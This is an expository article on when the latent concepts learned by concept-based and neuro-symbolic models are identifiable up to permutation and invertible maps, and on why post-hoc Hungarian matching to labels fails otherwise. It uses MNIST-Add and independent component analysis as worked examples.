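# Identifying latent concepts up to permutation and invertible maps, and when matching them to labels afterwards fails

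## Learned concepts that come without names

A concept-based model is a neural network that first turns an input, such as an image, into a small number of intermediate variables, called concepts, and then computes the final label from those variables alone. This design lets a person inspect the concepts to see what a prediction is based on. For example, if a driving system brakes because its "red light" variable is on, an engineer can check that reason. This helps only if the variable really tracks red lights, and often nobody has verified that it does. Annotating every training image with every concept in it is expensive, so developers commonly train on the final labels alone. Someone then has to work out what the intermediate variables stand for, usually by comparing them with a set of human annotations and giving each variable the name of the annotation that fits it best. Identifiability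 theory, the branch of statistics concerned with when data determine a model's hidden variables, provides the condition under which this naming can succeed.

### Two digits and a sum

Researchers usually study the problem using arithmetic on handwritten digits, where everyone agrees what the right concepts are. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images, each showing one digit from 0 to 9. In MNIST-Add, a task that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, a network receives two of these images and has to predict their sum. A training example for a 4 and a 5 consists of the two images and the label 9, with no record of which digit each image shows. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses MNIST-SumParity, a variant with less informative labels, as its running example. The label is 1 if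 the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.

The sum and parity labels carry very different amounts of information about the digits. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. A sum of 0 can only come from two 0s and a sum of 18 only from two 9s, but ten different pairs add up to 9. Parity splits the 100 pairs into two groups of 50, so neither parity label determines either digit.

The two digits are the ground-truth concepts, written G = (G₁, G₂). In the usual account of how the data are generated, some process first picks the digits g, then produces handwritten images x of them, and finally computes the label y from the digits by the rule of the task. The training set includes x and y but not g. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of how such models go wrong, therefore describes concepts without annotations as latent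 variables, which help generate the data but are not observed.

The network has two corresponding parts. The concept extractor, f, maps the images to learned concepts C = (C₁, C₂), in practice by giving a probability for each possible pair of values. The inference layer, β, maps the concept values to a label. In some systems, a programmer fixes the inference layer in advance with the rule Y = C₁ + C₂, and only the extractor learns. Models that combine a neural network with explicit rules like this are called neuro-symbolic. In other systems, the inference layer learns too, for instance as an empty ten-by-ten table whose hundred entries must be filled in during training.

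To talk about what an extractor has learned, it helps to get the handwriting out of the way. Take all the images that could show a given pair of digits g, run each through the extractor, and average the outputs:

α(g) = E[f(x)], with x drawn from the images that show g.

The concept map α is the function from true digits to learned concepts. If the extractor reads every 4 and every 5 correctly, α(4, 5) puts all its probability on (4, 5), and if it does the same for every other pair, α is the identity. If the extractor outputs 9 for one in ten of the 4s, α(4, 5) puts probability 0.9 on (4, 5) and 0.1 on (9, 5). If it outputs 8 for every 4 and 4 for every 8, α(4, 5) = (8, 5) with probability 1. This last extractor still distinguishes the digits perfectly, but it swaps two of the symbols.

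Nobody can compute α from the training set, because the training set does not contain g. What training can enforce is a condition on the two parts together. Write β\* for the true rule of the task. A model that fits its labels perfectly satisfies

β(α(g)) = β\*(g)

for every pair of digits g that occurs in the training data. The condition says something about the composition of extractor and inference layer and nothing about either of them separately.

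### Why the concepts are anonymous

If the inference layer is a learned table and one extractor reads both images, the ten symbols of a model that fits every sum can be permuted without changing any prediction. The extractor outputs the new symbol wherever it used to output the old one, and each table entry moves to the row and column of the new symbols. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such permutations, all with the same training loss, so training on the sums gives no reason to prefer the one in which the symbol "4" goes with images of a 4. If each image has its own extractor, the symbols for the left and right digits can be permuted independently, which gives (10!)², or about 13 trillion, equivalent models.

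Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Learning*, built a system whose learned concepts come without names. In one trained network, symbol 0 stood for the digit 4 and symbol 1 for the digit 7. The learned addition table had an 11 in row 0, column 1, which is correct for 4 and 7 but wrong if the symbol numbers are read as digits. Bortolotti and colleagues call such concepts "anonymous" and note that a user has to work out which concept is which before they can interpret the learned inference layer.

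The difficulty can remain even when a programmer supplies a rule with named slots, a case that Marconato and colleagues discuss. Somebody who writes a program for adding two digits will probably define ten yes-or-no variables for the left digit and ten for the right, and assume that each variable represents what it is named for. But a network that processes both images together and is trained only on sums may use the first ten variables for the right digit and the other ten for the left, because the sum is the same in either order. Training does not tie the content of a slot to the name the programmer gave it.

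The swap exchanges the names of whole variables, so that C₁ tracks G₂ and C₂ tracks G₁, while the reshuffling keeps each variable in place but mislabels its values. A model can have both problems, so a procedure for naming its concepts has to handle both.

### Matching, step by step

The procedure is called post-hoc matching because it takes place after training and does not change the extractor's weights. It needs examples that people have labeled with the true concepts. For the digit tasks, these are image pairs with both digits labeled, and there must be enough pairs for each digit to appear many times. One runs the extractor on these examples and records its outputs next to the labels.

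The next step is to score every pair of a learned concept and a true one. For numerical concepts, the absolute correlation is enough. For digits, the score should allow for relabelled values, because plain agreement would penalize an extractor that outputs 8 for every 4, even though only the labelling differs. Such a score can be computed from the confusion matrix, a ten-by-ten table that counts how often each learned value occurs with each true value. Each learned value is matched to a different true value so that the matched cells contain as many examples as possible, and the score is the share of all examples in those cells. For a network with swapped digits, the table of C₁ against the left digit is nearly flat, and the score is not much above 0.1, the level expected by chance when all ten digits are equally common. The table of C₁ against the right digit has one large entry in each row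 and column, and the score is close to 1.

The scores form a matrix with a row for each learned concept and a column for each true one. The third step is to choose the assignment with the highest total score, where an assignment pairs each learned concept with a different true one. The last step is to rename each learned concept after its partner, and each of its values after the value it was matched with. If the inference layer is a learned table, its rows and columns have to be reordered in the same way, or the renamed concepts would feed into a rule written for the old symbols.

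The right assignment of learned concepts to true ones can be hard to choose. The matrix below gives invented scores for three learned and three true concepts. If the scores are absolute correlations, the first two true concepts must be correlated with each other, because independent digits would not produce the first row.

| | G₁ | G₂ | G₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C₂ | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
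| C₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Matching each learned concept to its highest-scoring partner fails, because C₁ and C₂ both go to G₁. Matching C₁ to G₂, C₂ to G₁ and C₃ to G₃ gives a total of 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.7 = 2.35. Repeatedly taking the largest entry left in the matrix and crossing out its row and column gives a lower total. This method matches C₁ to G₁ at 0.9, then C₃ to G₃ at 0.7, and leaves C₂ with G₂ at 0.2, for a total of 1.8. Moving C₁ to G₂ lowers its score by 0.1, but it frees G₁ for C₂, whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.85.

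With three concepts, one can list all six assignments and confirm that none has a total above 2.35. Ten concepts have over 3.5 million assignments, and listing them soon becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best assignment without listing them all, and in its modern form the work grows with the cube of the number of concepts. It gives each row and column a number so that no entry of the matrix exceeds the sum of its row number and column number. Because an assignment uses each row and column once, its total can't exceed the sum of all these numbers. In the example, the row numbers 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7 and the column numbers 0.1, 0 and 0 meet this requirement and add up to 2.35, so the assignment that reaches 2.35 is a best one. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the assignment in turn until the assignment's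 total equals the sum of the numbers.

The same computation can match values as well as variables, with a confusion matrix in place of the matrix of scores. It also works when the two sets being matched differ in size. If an extractor has twenty symbols for ten digits, ten of the symbols stay unmatched.

### Who has used it, and on what condition

Daniele and colleagues used matching on values in a nearly ideal case. For each image, a network in their system assigns a confidence to every symbol. The system picks the symbol with the highest confidence (during training it sometimes picks one at random), looks up the entry for the two chosen symbols in the learned table, and compares the result with the true sum. The prediction's confidence is the lowest of the confidences that went into it. Training raises this confidence after a correct sum and lowers it after a wrong one, so each example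 adjusts either the reading of one image or one entry of the table. Over ten runs, the system predicted an average of 98.8 percent of the sums correctly, compared with 97.2 to 97.9 percent for three earlier systems whose developers had supplied the rule of addition.

To check whether the learned table was addition, they computed the confusion matrix of digits against symbols. Each row and each column had one high entry, but these entries were scattered. They then found the column order that put the most weight on the diagonal and applied it to the rows and columns of the rule table, which then read as an ordinary addition table. Because a single network processes each image separately, it was clear which variable belonged to which image, and only the values needed names.

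The names are for the human reader. In a further experiment, the same researchers kept the trained extractor as a starting point, discarded the addition table, and had the system learn subtraction from one example for each pair of digits. It got 98.1 percent of the differences right without being told which symbol stood for which digit.

Marconato and colleagues and Bortolotti and colleagues both also list *From Perception to Programs* (Tang and Ellis, 2023) as using post-hoc matching. Tang and Ellis train an extractor together with short programs that operate on its symbols. An earlier workshop version (Tang and Ellis, 2022) describes the set-up in detail. Photographs from ten classes stand for the numbers 1 to 10, each input consists of three photographs, and the target is the value of a hidden arithmetic formula. Five hundred formulas share one extractor. The workshop version compares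 the learned symbols with the true numbers by mean squared error. This is a stricter test than matching, because an extractor that consistently assigned 5 to cats when their true number was 3 would count as wrong. The programs consist of ordinary addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the extractor has to work for hundreds of formulas, so it has much less freedom to relabel the classes than it would with a table that starts out empty.

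In an overview first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, Marconato and colleagues state that Hungarian matching works only insofar as the extractor identifies the ground-truth concepts up to a permutation of their indices and element-wise invertible maps. This means that every learned concept has to be a reversible recoding of exactly one true concept. An extractor that has learned all ten digits under shuffled symbols meets the condition, but one that outputs the same symbol for two different digits does not. Marconato and colleagues add that a model is unlikely to meet the condition by chance, because latent variables are hard to identify at all. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, the matching recovers the exact correspondence if the condition holds, but the correspondence can be arbitrarily hard to recover if it fails. Running the algorithm does not reveal whether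 the condition holds, since it returns a best assignment for any matrix of numbers.

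## What it means to identify concepts up to permutation and invertible maps

Statisticians call a model identifiable if an unlimited supply of observations would determine its parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, state the strict version as a condition on pairs of parameter settings. If P_θ is the distribution of observations under the setting θ, the model is identifiable when

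P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂,

so that no two different settings produce the same data.

Their example compares two models of a coin. In the first, the only parameter is the probability of heads, which we can learn from enough tosses. The second model replaces the coin with a program that draws a hidden number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if z is at least 0. The probability of heads now depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4. With more tosses we can estimate the ratio more precisely, but no number of tosses can tell us which of these two settings produced the data.

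Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, likewise ask whether one could in principle recover the parameters if one knew the distribution of the observed variables exactly. A proof of identifiability therefore does not guarantee that training on a finite dataset will succeed. But if a model is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not make it identifiable.

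### From one answer to a class of answers

For latent variables, the parameters of interest are the distribution p from which the latent variables z come and the mixing function φ that turns them into an observation, x = φ(z). Suppose a second pair, (φ′, p′), gives x exactly the same distribution. Most of the theory assumes that both mixing functions are invertible and can produce the same set of observations, so that every image has one latent value under each model. One can then start from a latent value z of the first model, produce the image, and read off the latent value z′ that the second model assigns to it:

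z′ = h(z), with h = φ′⁻¹ ∘ φ.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, prove that the two models fit the observations equally well exactly when h turns the distribution p into p′. Under the relaxed definition that follows from this, the model is identifiable up to a stated class of maps H if, whenever two of its parameter settings give x the same distribution, the map h between their latent variables belongs to H. The strict requirement on latent variables is the case where H contains only the identity.

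When one of the two models is the true process and the other is a trained network, h leads from ground-truth concepts to learned ones. It is then the concept map α from the digit examples. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write the definition in this form: an encoder identifies the latent factors up to a class if applying it after the mixing function gives a member of that class. (For digits, the latent variables also include the handwriting, which α averages out.)

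Data alone cannot determine a unique set of latent variables. If a model has latent variables z and mixing function φ, then for any invertible map h, the model with latent variables z′ = h(z) and mixing function φ ∘ h⁻¹ produces the same images, so it fits any dataset equally well. Only an assumption that the new model violates can exclude it. Some assumptions exclude many alternatives, but the usual ones treat all latent variables alike and do not specify their units. For example, two independent variables stay independent when each is recoded separately, as Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* Swapping the variables also preserves their independence.

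Two models are equivalent if they cannot be told apart using the data and the assumptions. The remaining models form an equivalence class, provided that this relation has three properties: every model is equivalent to itself; if A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A; and if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. If two laboratories train the same identifiable model on unlimited data, each learns concepts that differ from the true ones by a map in H. The last two properties then imply that the two laboratories' concepts also differ from each other by a map in H.

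### The usual classes, from strict to loose

The table shows one pair of latent variables under each of the most common classes. The last column gives the result for z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1.

| Class | Formula | An allowed result for (z₁, z₂) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | z′ = z | (z₁, z₂) | (3, 1) |
| Permutation and scaling | z′ = PDz | (2z₂, −z₁) | (2, −3) |
| Permutation and element-wise invertible maps | z′ᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) | (z₂³, −z₁) | (1, −3) |
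| Recovery of blocks | z′_B = h_B(z_B) for each block B | (z₁ + z₂³, z₂), with a further variable z₃ kept apart | (4, 1) |
| Affine maps | z′ = Az + b | ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Any invertible map | z′ = h(z) | (u, z₂ + u³), where u = z₁ + z₂³ | (4, 65) |

P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the variables, and D is a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries, which rescales each variable. The permutation π does the same reordering in the element-wise formula. Each hᵢ is an invertible function of one variable, and each h_B is an invertible function of all variables in a block. A is an invertible matrix, and b is a fixed vector.

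Exact recovery, which Xi and Bloem-Reddy call strong identifiability, means that any two models with the same observable distribution assign the same latent value to practically every observation. For linear independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed sources such as overlapping voices in recordings, the classical result is identification up to permutation and scaling. Gresele and colleagues restate the theorem that if the mixing function is a matrix and the sources are independent, with at most one of them Gaussian, only the order and scale of the sources remain undetermined.

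With nonlinear mixing, a learned variable may be any invertible function of the true one, not just a rescaling of it. Gresele and colleagues describe identifiability up to permutation and element-wise invertible maps as the strongest form possible here without further assumptions about the form of the functions. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with an electrical circuit that has an ambient temperature T, a resistance R, a current I and a voltage V. Permutation and scaling allow the learned variables (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V). Element-wise invertible maps also allow (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V), where each variable still represents a single quantity but on an unevenly spaced scale.

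The result (z₂³, −z₁) belongs to this class because each learned variable depends on only one true variable, and a cube root and a change of sign recover z₂ and z₁. Squaring z₂ would not qualify if z₂ takes both signs, since 2 and −2 would become the same value. Membership can also be checked with derivatives. The matrix of partial derivatives of (z₂³, −z₁) has rows (0, 3z₂²) and (−1, 0), so each learned variable depends on just one true variable. For a rotation by 45 degrees, all four entries are about 0.71 or −0.71, so each learned variable depends on both true variables. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses a matrix condition of this type to prove its main theorem. It shows that a matrix is the product of a permutation matrix and a diagonal matrix, and concludes that all latent concepts are identifiable up to a permutation and element-wise invertible maps.

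The rotation shows what goes wrong in the looser classes. Its first variable, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, equals 1.41 when the true values are (3, 1) and also when they are (5, 3). It measures a difference, so neither "z₁" nor "z₂" would be a correct name for it. Yet the rotation loses no information, because adding the two learned variables and dividing by √2 returns z₁. Block recovery allows this mixing only within groups of variables. For example, a model might recover an object's position separately from its colour, but encode the position in two numbers, neither of which is the horizontal or the vertical coordinate.

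Neither the affine class nor the element-wise class contains the other, since cubing a variable is element-wise but not affine, and a rotation is affine but not element-wise. Which class is good enough depends on the purpose. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) observes that affine identifiability may suffice for a classifier trained on the learned variables, because flat decision boundaries remain flat after an affine map. It does not suffice for causal discovery methods that test individual latent variables for independence, or for naming, which needs each learned variable to depend on a single true one.

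The formula also requires the permutation π and the functions hᵢ to be the same for all inputs. Suppose an extractor's first variable tracks the left digit in images with thin strokes and the right digit in images with thick ones. Its concepts are a permutation of the true ones on every image, but no single name fits the first variable across all images. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) addresses this problem for unrecorded actions. Its first results identify the actions separately at each observation, up to a permutation that may change between observations. A further theorem assumes that the space of observations is connected and uses continuity to reduce these to one global permutation. This works because permutations cannot change gradually, so any change would require a jump somewhere.

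### Concepts with finitely many values

Digits, shapes and yes-or-no attributes have no continuous scale to stretch, so an invertible map on one such variable only reshuffles its values. *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines component-wise identifiability with the same formula as in the continuous case, Cᵢ = hᵢ(G_π(i)) in the notation used here, so that each learned concept contains full information about one true concept and none about the others. Here π reorders whole concepts, and each hᵢ relabels the values within one concept.

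A relabelling of ten digits can put them in any order. But a continuous invertible function on an interval can only preserve or reverse the order of the values, so large values stay together at one end.

Since the two operations are separate, one can count the class by multiplying. There are k! ways to order k concepts. If each has m values, there are m! ways to relabel each one, which gives

k! (m!)ᵏ

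maps in total. Two ten-valued digits allow 2 × (10!)², or about 2.6 × 10¹³. This looks like a lot of ambiguity until one compares it with the number of all invertible maps on the 100 pairs of digits, which is 100!, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷. (If the concepts have different numbers of values, they cannot swap places. A digit and a two-valued colour allow only 10! × 2! maps.)

For two yes-or-no concepts the numbers are small enough to inspect. The formula gives 8 maps, and the four possible pairs of values have 4! = 24 invertible maps altogether. In each of the other 16, one of the two learned concepts depends on whether the true concepts agree. Here is one of them:

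| True pair (G₁, G₂) | Learned pair (C₁, C₂) |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

C₁ is a faithful copy of G₁. C₂ is 1 when the true values differ, so C₂ alone doesn't determine either of them.

Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, study yes-or-no latent variables, such as whether a student has mastered addition. They treat the two ambiguities as separate and fundamental. The labels of two skills can be swapped, and so can the meanings of 0 and 1 for any skill. Three skills therefore have 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent descriptions, whereas allowing every invertible map on the eight combinations of skills would give 8! = 40,320.

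Proofs in the discrete case often identify the joint states of the variables up to permutation first, and then have to narrow this to a permutation of the variables. One step in *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) identifies the 2ᴷ joint states of K binary variables up to an arbitrary permutation of those states, and the paper calls narrowing this to a permutation of the K variables a nontrivial problem. The theorem of Kong and colleagues has the same two stages. It first recovers the discrete variables as a whole up to any invertible function, which is block recovery with a single block, and then separates the individual concepts under additional conditions.

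The second stage is necessary because the data do not determine how many concepts there are. Kong and colleagues explain that two discrete variables can be combined into one, with a value for every combination, without changing the distribution of the observations. For example, two digits with ten values each become one concept with a hundred values. Similarly, in the circuit described by Joshi and colleagues, temperature and current determine resistance and voltage. A learner could return all four quantities or only temperature and current, and they consider both descriptions valid. "The true concepts" in the definition are therefore the ones somebody has chosen in advance, at a level of detail that suits their purpose.

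The definition also doesn't allow occasional mistakes. An extractor that outputs 9 for one in ten of the 4s doesn't meet the definition, although matching would still find sensible names for its concepts.

### What identification is not

A representation can preserve all information without identifying the concepts people would recognize. For example, an extractor might output the left-hand digit as C₁ and the last digit of the sum as C₂, which maps (4, 5) to (4, 9) and (7, 8) to (7, 5). This map is invertible, because subtracting C₁ from C₂, and adding 10 if the result is negative, recovers the right-hand digit. But C₂ depends on both digits, so this map, one of the 100! invertible maps on digit pairs, lies outside the class of 2.6 × 10¹³.

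The same extractor shows that independent concepts need not be the true ones. If the two digits are independent and all ten values are equally common, C₁ and C₂ are also independent, because each last digit of the sum has probability one tenth whatever the left digit is. Gresele and colleagues describe continuous versions of this, in which the learned variables are statistically independent but still mix the true sources. Conversely, the true concepts can be dependent. If a thermostat makes the temperature and the current in a circuit correlated, a model that recovers both perfectly has correlated concepts. *ICE-BeeM* extends Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiability results to latent variables that depend on each other.

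Identification does not concern the weights of the network, and two networks can have identical concepts with no weights in common. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) treats the functions that a network computes as the parameters. Many settings of the weights give the same function. In a network of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Xi and Bloem-Reddy likewise caution that their identifiability results do not necessarily extend to the network weights.

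For matching, the most important distinction is between identifying a concept and naming it. An identifiability theorem establishes that some permutation π and some functions hᵢ connect the learned concepts to the true ones, but naming the concepts requires knowing which permutation and which functions. Statisticians have long faced this problem in mixture models, which describe a population as a blend of several groups. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) notes that the numbering of the groups is arbitrary in both the true model and the fitted one, so the first fitted group can't be treated as an estimate of the first true group. With r groups, at least r! parameter settings give the same distribution. Allman and colleagues call this "label swapping" and consider identifiability up to relabelling largely enough for practical use.

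Even exact recovery of the latent variables does not tell us which concept each one represents. Two models may both assign the value 0.7 to the first latent variable for a given image, but we cannot tell from this whether the variable is a brightness or an angle.

### Why labels are necessary, and why few may be enough

If people in some country wrote the same digits as everyone else but called the symbol 4 "eight" and the symbol 8 "four", their handwritten digits would look exactly like MNIST. Any procedure that uses only the images must return the same names there as elsewhere, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two places. The order of the concepts is also a convention, because nothing in a picture of two digits determines which one is listed as G₁.

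Connecting names to data requires outside information, though not necessarily an annotation of each digit. If we know that 1 is the most common digit in a collection, we can use frequencies to identify its symbol, but that knowledge is also about a named concept. Labels for the final task can also narrow the possibilities, but they constrain the concepts and the inference layer jointly.

A few annotations can resolve the remaining ambiguity. Suppose an extractor for two digits meets the condition without errors. Ten annotated pairs, (0, 1), (1, 2) and so on up to (9, 0), show every digit once on each side. They determine how the values are relabelled for either order of the concepts, but not the order itself, because each digit in these pairs determines the other. Adding the pair (0, 0) determines the order, so eleven annotated pairs are enough to select one map out of 26 trillion. If the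 extractor could be any invertible map on pairs of digits, annotating one pair would reveal almost nothing about the rest, and 99 of the 100 different pairs would need annotations. Real extractors make errors, so they need more annotations in practice, but a few examples can still determine the names for all combinations because the condition only allows reordering the concepts and relabelling each one's values separately.

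Similarly, once we know which continuous concept a learned variable matches, two exact annotations with different values determine the variable's scale and shift. If the variable and the concept are related by an unknown curve, such as a cube, we need annotations spread over the curve's whole range.

Without annotations, the ambiguity is harmless for some uses but not for others. Khemakhem and colleagues remark in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that element-wise recodings may be inconsequential in many applications. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider a task safe if its result is the same for every model in the equivalence class. Testing whether a latent variable is independent of an observed one meets this criterion, since an invertible recoding cannot create or destroy independence. People often demonstrate learned concepts by increasing one latent variable by a fixed amount and looking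 at how the generated image changes, which does not meet the criterion. If the learned variable is the cube of the true one, increasing it from 1 to 2 moves the true variable from 1 to 1.26, but increasing it from 27 to 28 moves the true variable only from 3 to 3.04. Someone who has used annotations to identify the cubic relationship can take the cube root of the learned variable, make the change on the true scale, and cube the result.

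## Why observations alone do not identify latent variables

A common way to look for the true latent variables is to assume they are independent and search for a transformation of the data with independent outputs. This almost always works when the observations are linear mixtures of the latent variables, but it fails when the mixing function can be any invertible function.

### Rotating Gaussian sources

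Suppose two loudspeakers play at once, and two microphones each record a weighted sum of their signals. Let z₁ and z₂ be the two signals at some moment, and assume for now that they are independent and that each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. The microphones record

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂.

Only x₁ and x₂ are available, and the task is to recover z₁ and z₂, which the literature on this problem calls the sources. Consider the result of rotating the sources by 45 degrees:

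z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation leaves unchanged. The rotated variables are therefore also independent and standard normal. In terms of these variables, the recordings are

x₁ = 0.71z₁′ + 2.12z₂′ and x₂ = 1.41z₂′.

Both descriptions give x₁ and x₂ means of 0, variances of 5 and 2, and a covariance of 3. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means, variances and covariances, so no amount of recording can distinguish the two descriptions. They still describe different rooms, because the second microphone picks up both loudspeakers equally in the original description but only one of them in the rotated description.

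The covariance of z₁′ with z₁ is 1/√2, because the z₂ term contributes nothing. Since both variables have variance 1, their correlation is also 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlation of z₁′ with z₂ is −0.71, and z₂′ has a correlation of 0.71 with both sources. Each loudspeaker therefore contributes half the variance of each learned variable. A rotation by 10 degrees would give absolute correlations of 0.98 and 0.17 and would fit the recordings just as well.

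This problem is much older than neural networks. In factor analysis, statisticians call it the factor rotation indeterminacy. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain it by counting. A mixing matrix for n sources has n² entries, but a covariance matrix is symmetric and so contains only n(n + 1)/2 different numbers. With ten sources, there are only 55 numbers to determine 100 unknowns. That leaves 45 free parameters, which are the angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

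### How non-Gaussian sources fix the angle

We can always use covariances to transform the recordings linearly so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, a step called whitening. If the sources also have variance 1, the mixing that remains after whitening is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and only its angle is unknown.

Suppose now that both sources are uniform on the same interval centered at 0. The pairs (z₁, z₂) fill a square evenly, and after a rotation by 45 degrees they fill a diamond. The rotated coordinates z₁′ and z₂′ are uncorrelated but not independent. When z₁′ is at its maximum, the point is at the right-hand corner and z₂′ must be 0, but when z₁′ is 0, z₂′ can take any value in its range. A test of independence can therefore distinguish the true sources from the rotated variables.

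One way to find the right angle is to measure how far each candidate variable is from a Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, analyses a measure called excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. If independent sources with variance 1 are combined with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1, the excess kurtosis of the combination is

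w₁⁴ kurt(z₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(z₂) + …

At 45 degrees, both squared weights are ½ and both fourth powers are ¼, so a mixture of two uniform sources has an excess kurtosis of −0.6. This mixture is closer to Gaussian than either source. Only a single source reaches −1.2, so we can recover one by turning the angle until the excess kurtosis is as far from 0 as possible.

Kurtosis is a convenient tool, but identifiability doesn't depend on it. Forré gives the example of a variable that is 0 with probability ⅔ and takes the values a and −a with probability ⅙ each. Its excess kurtosis is 0 although it is not Gaussian, and the theorem still covers it.

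For sources with smooth densities, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof. With two sources, it comes down to one derivative. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are a rotation of the true sources by an angle θ, and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the true densities. The log density of (y₁, y₂) is

ℓ₁(y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ) + ℓ₂(−y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ).

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, this must be a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so differentiating it once with respect to each variable must give 0:

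sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)] = 0 for all z₁ and z₂.

If sin θ cos θ is 0, the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, and y₁ and y₂ are the true sources up to order and sign. Otherwise ℓ₁″(z₁) must equal ℓ₂″(z₂) for every combination of values, which requires both to be the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so the source is Gaussian. The angle can therefore differ from a multiple of 90 degrees only if both sources are Gaussian.

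*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible, and contrasts it with principal component analysis, which only removes correlations. The classical theorem that allows at most one Gaussian source is usually credited to Comon, though its mathematics goes back to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s. Forré's version needs neither smooth densities nor finite variances. Two Gaussian sources among many are enough to make identification fail, because they can be rotated into each other while the rest stay fixed.

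### Independent variables from any data

The proof above considers only rotations. If the mixing function can be nonlinear, we also have to rule out every nonlinear map from the true sources to other independent variables, and there are far too many for us to do that.

Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the basic construction to Georges Darmois in 1952. It starts from two observed variables with continuous distributions. The first step replaces x₁ with the probability of a value no larger than x₁:

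u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁).

This is the rank of x₁ as a fraction. A tenth of all observations have a u₁ below 0.1 and half have a u₁ below 0.5, so u₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of x₁ was. The second step does the same for x₂, but only among observations with the same x₁:

u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

For every fixed value of x₁, u₂ is again uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of x₁ and hence of u₁. If there is a third variable, we rank it among observations that agree on the first two, and so on.

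Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight, which are strongly related. The construction turns them into a height percentile among all people and a weight percentile among people of the same height. Someone's height percentile gives no information about whether they are heavy or light for their height, so the new variables are independent. Starting with weight instead gives a weight percentile among all people and a height percentile among people of the same weight. Both pairs are independent and preserve all the information in the measurements, so independence gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

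An example with known sources shows how far the result can be from the truth. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose we observe their sum x₁ = z₁ + z₂ along with x₂ = z₂. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)²/2 and u₂ = z₂/(z₁ + z₂).

(For larger sums the formulas are similar, with 1 − z₁ and 1 − z₂ replacing the sources.) For smaller sums, u₁ measures the total and u₂ is the second source's share of it. The sources (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6) differ in both values but have the same u₂, about 0.67. The sources (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.3) have the same u₁. Neither learned variable is a recoding of either source, but u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform, exactly like z₁ and z₂.

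The mixing in this example is linear, so linear independent component analysis would recover the true sources. Its restriction to linear maps excludes the false solution, u₁ and u₂, because they are not linear functions of the data. A neural network that can represent curved functions has no such restriction.

The construction also works if the true latent variables are dependent. Its outputs are independent even then, as Gresele and colleagues point out, so they cannot be the true variables.

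Its first output is only a recoding of x₁, so if x₁ is the brightness of the top left pixel of an image, that brightness counts as an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, because by the same reasoning any observed variable would qualify. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that if one first replaces x₁ with another function of the data, keeping the overall transformation invertible, that function becomes the first component.

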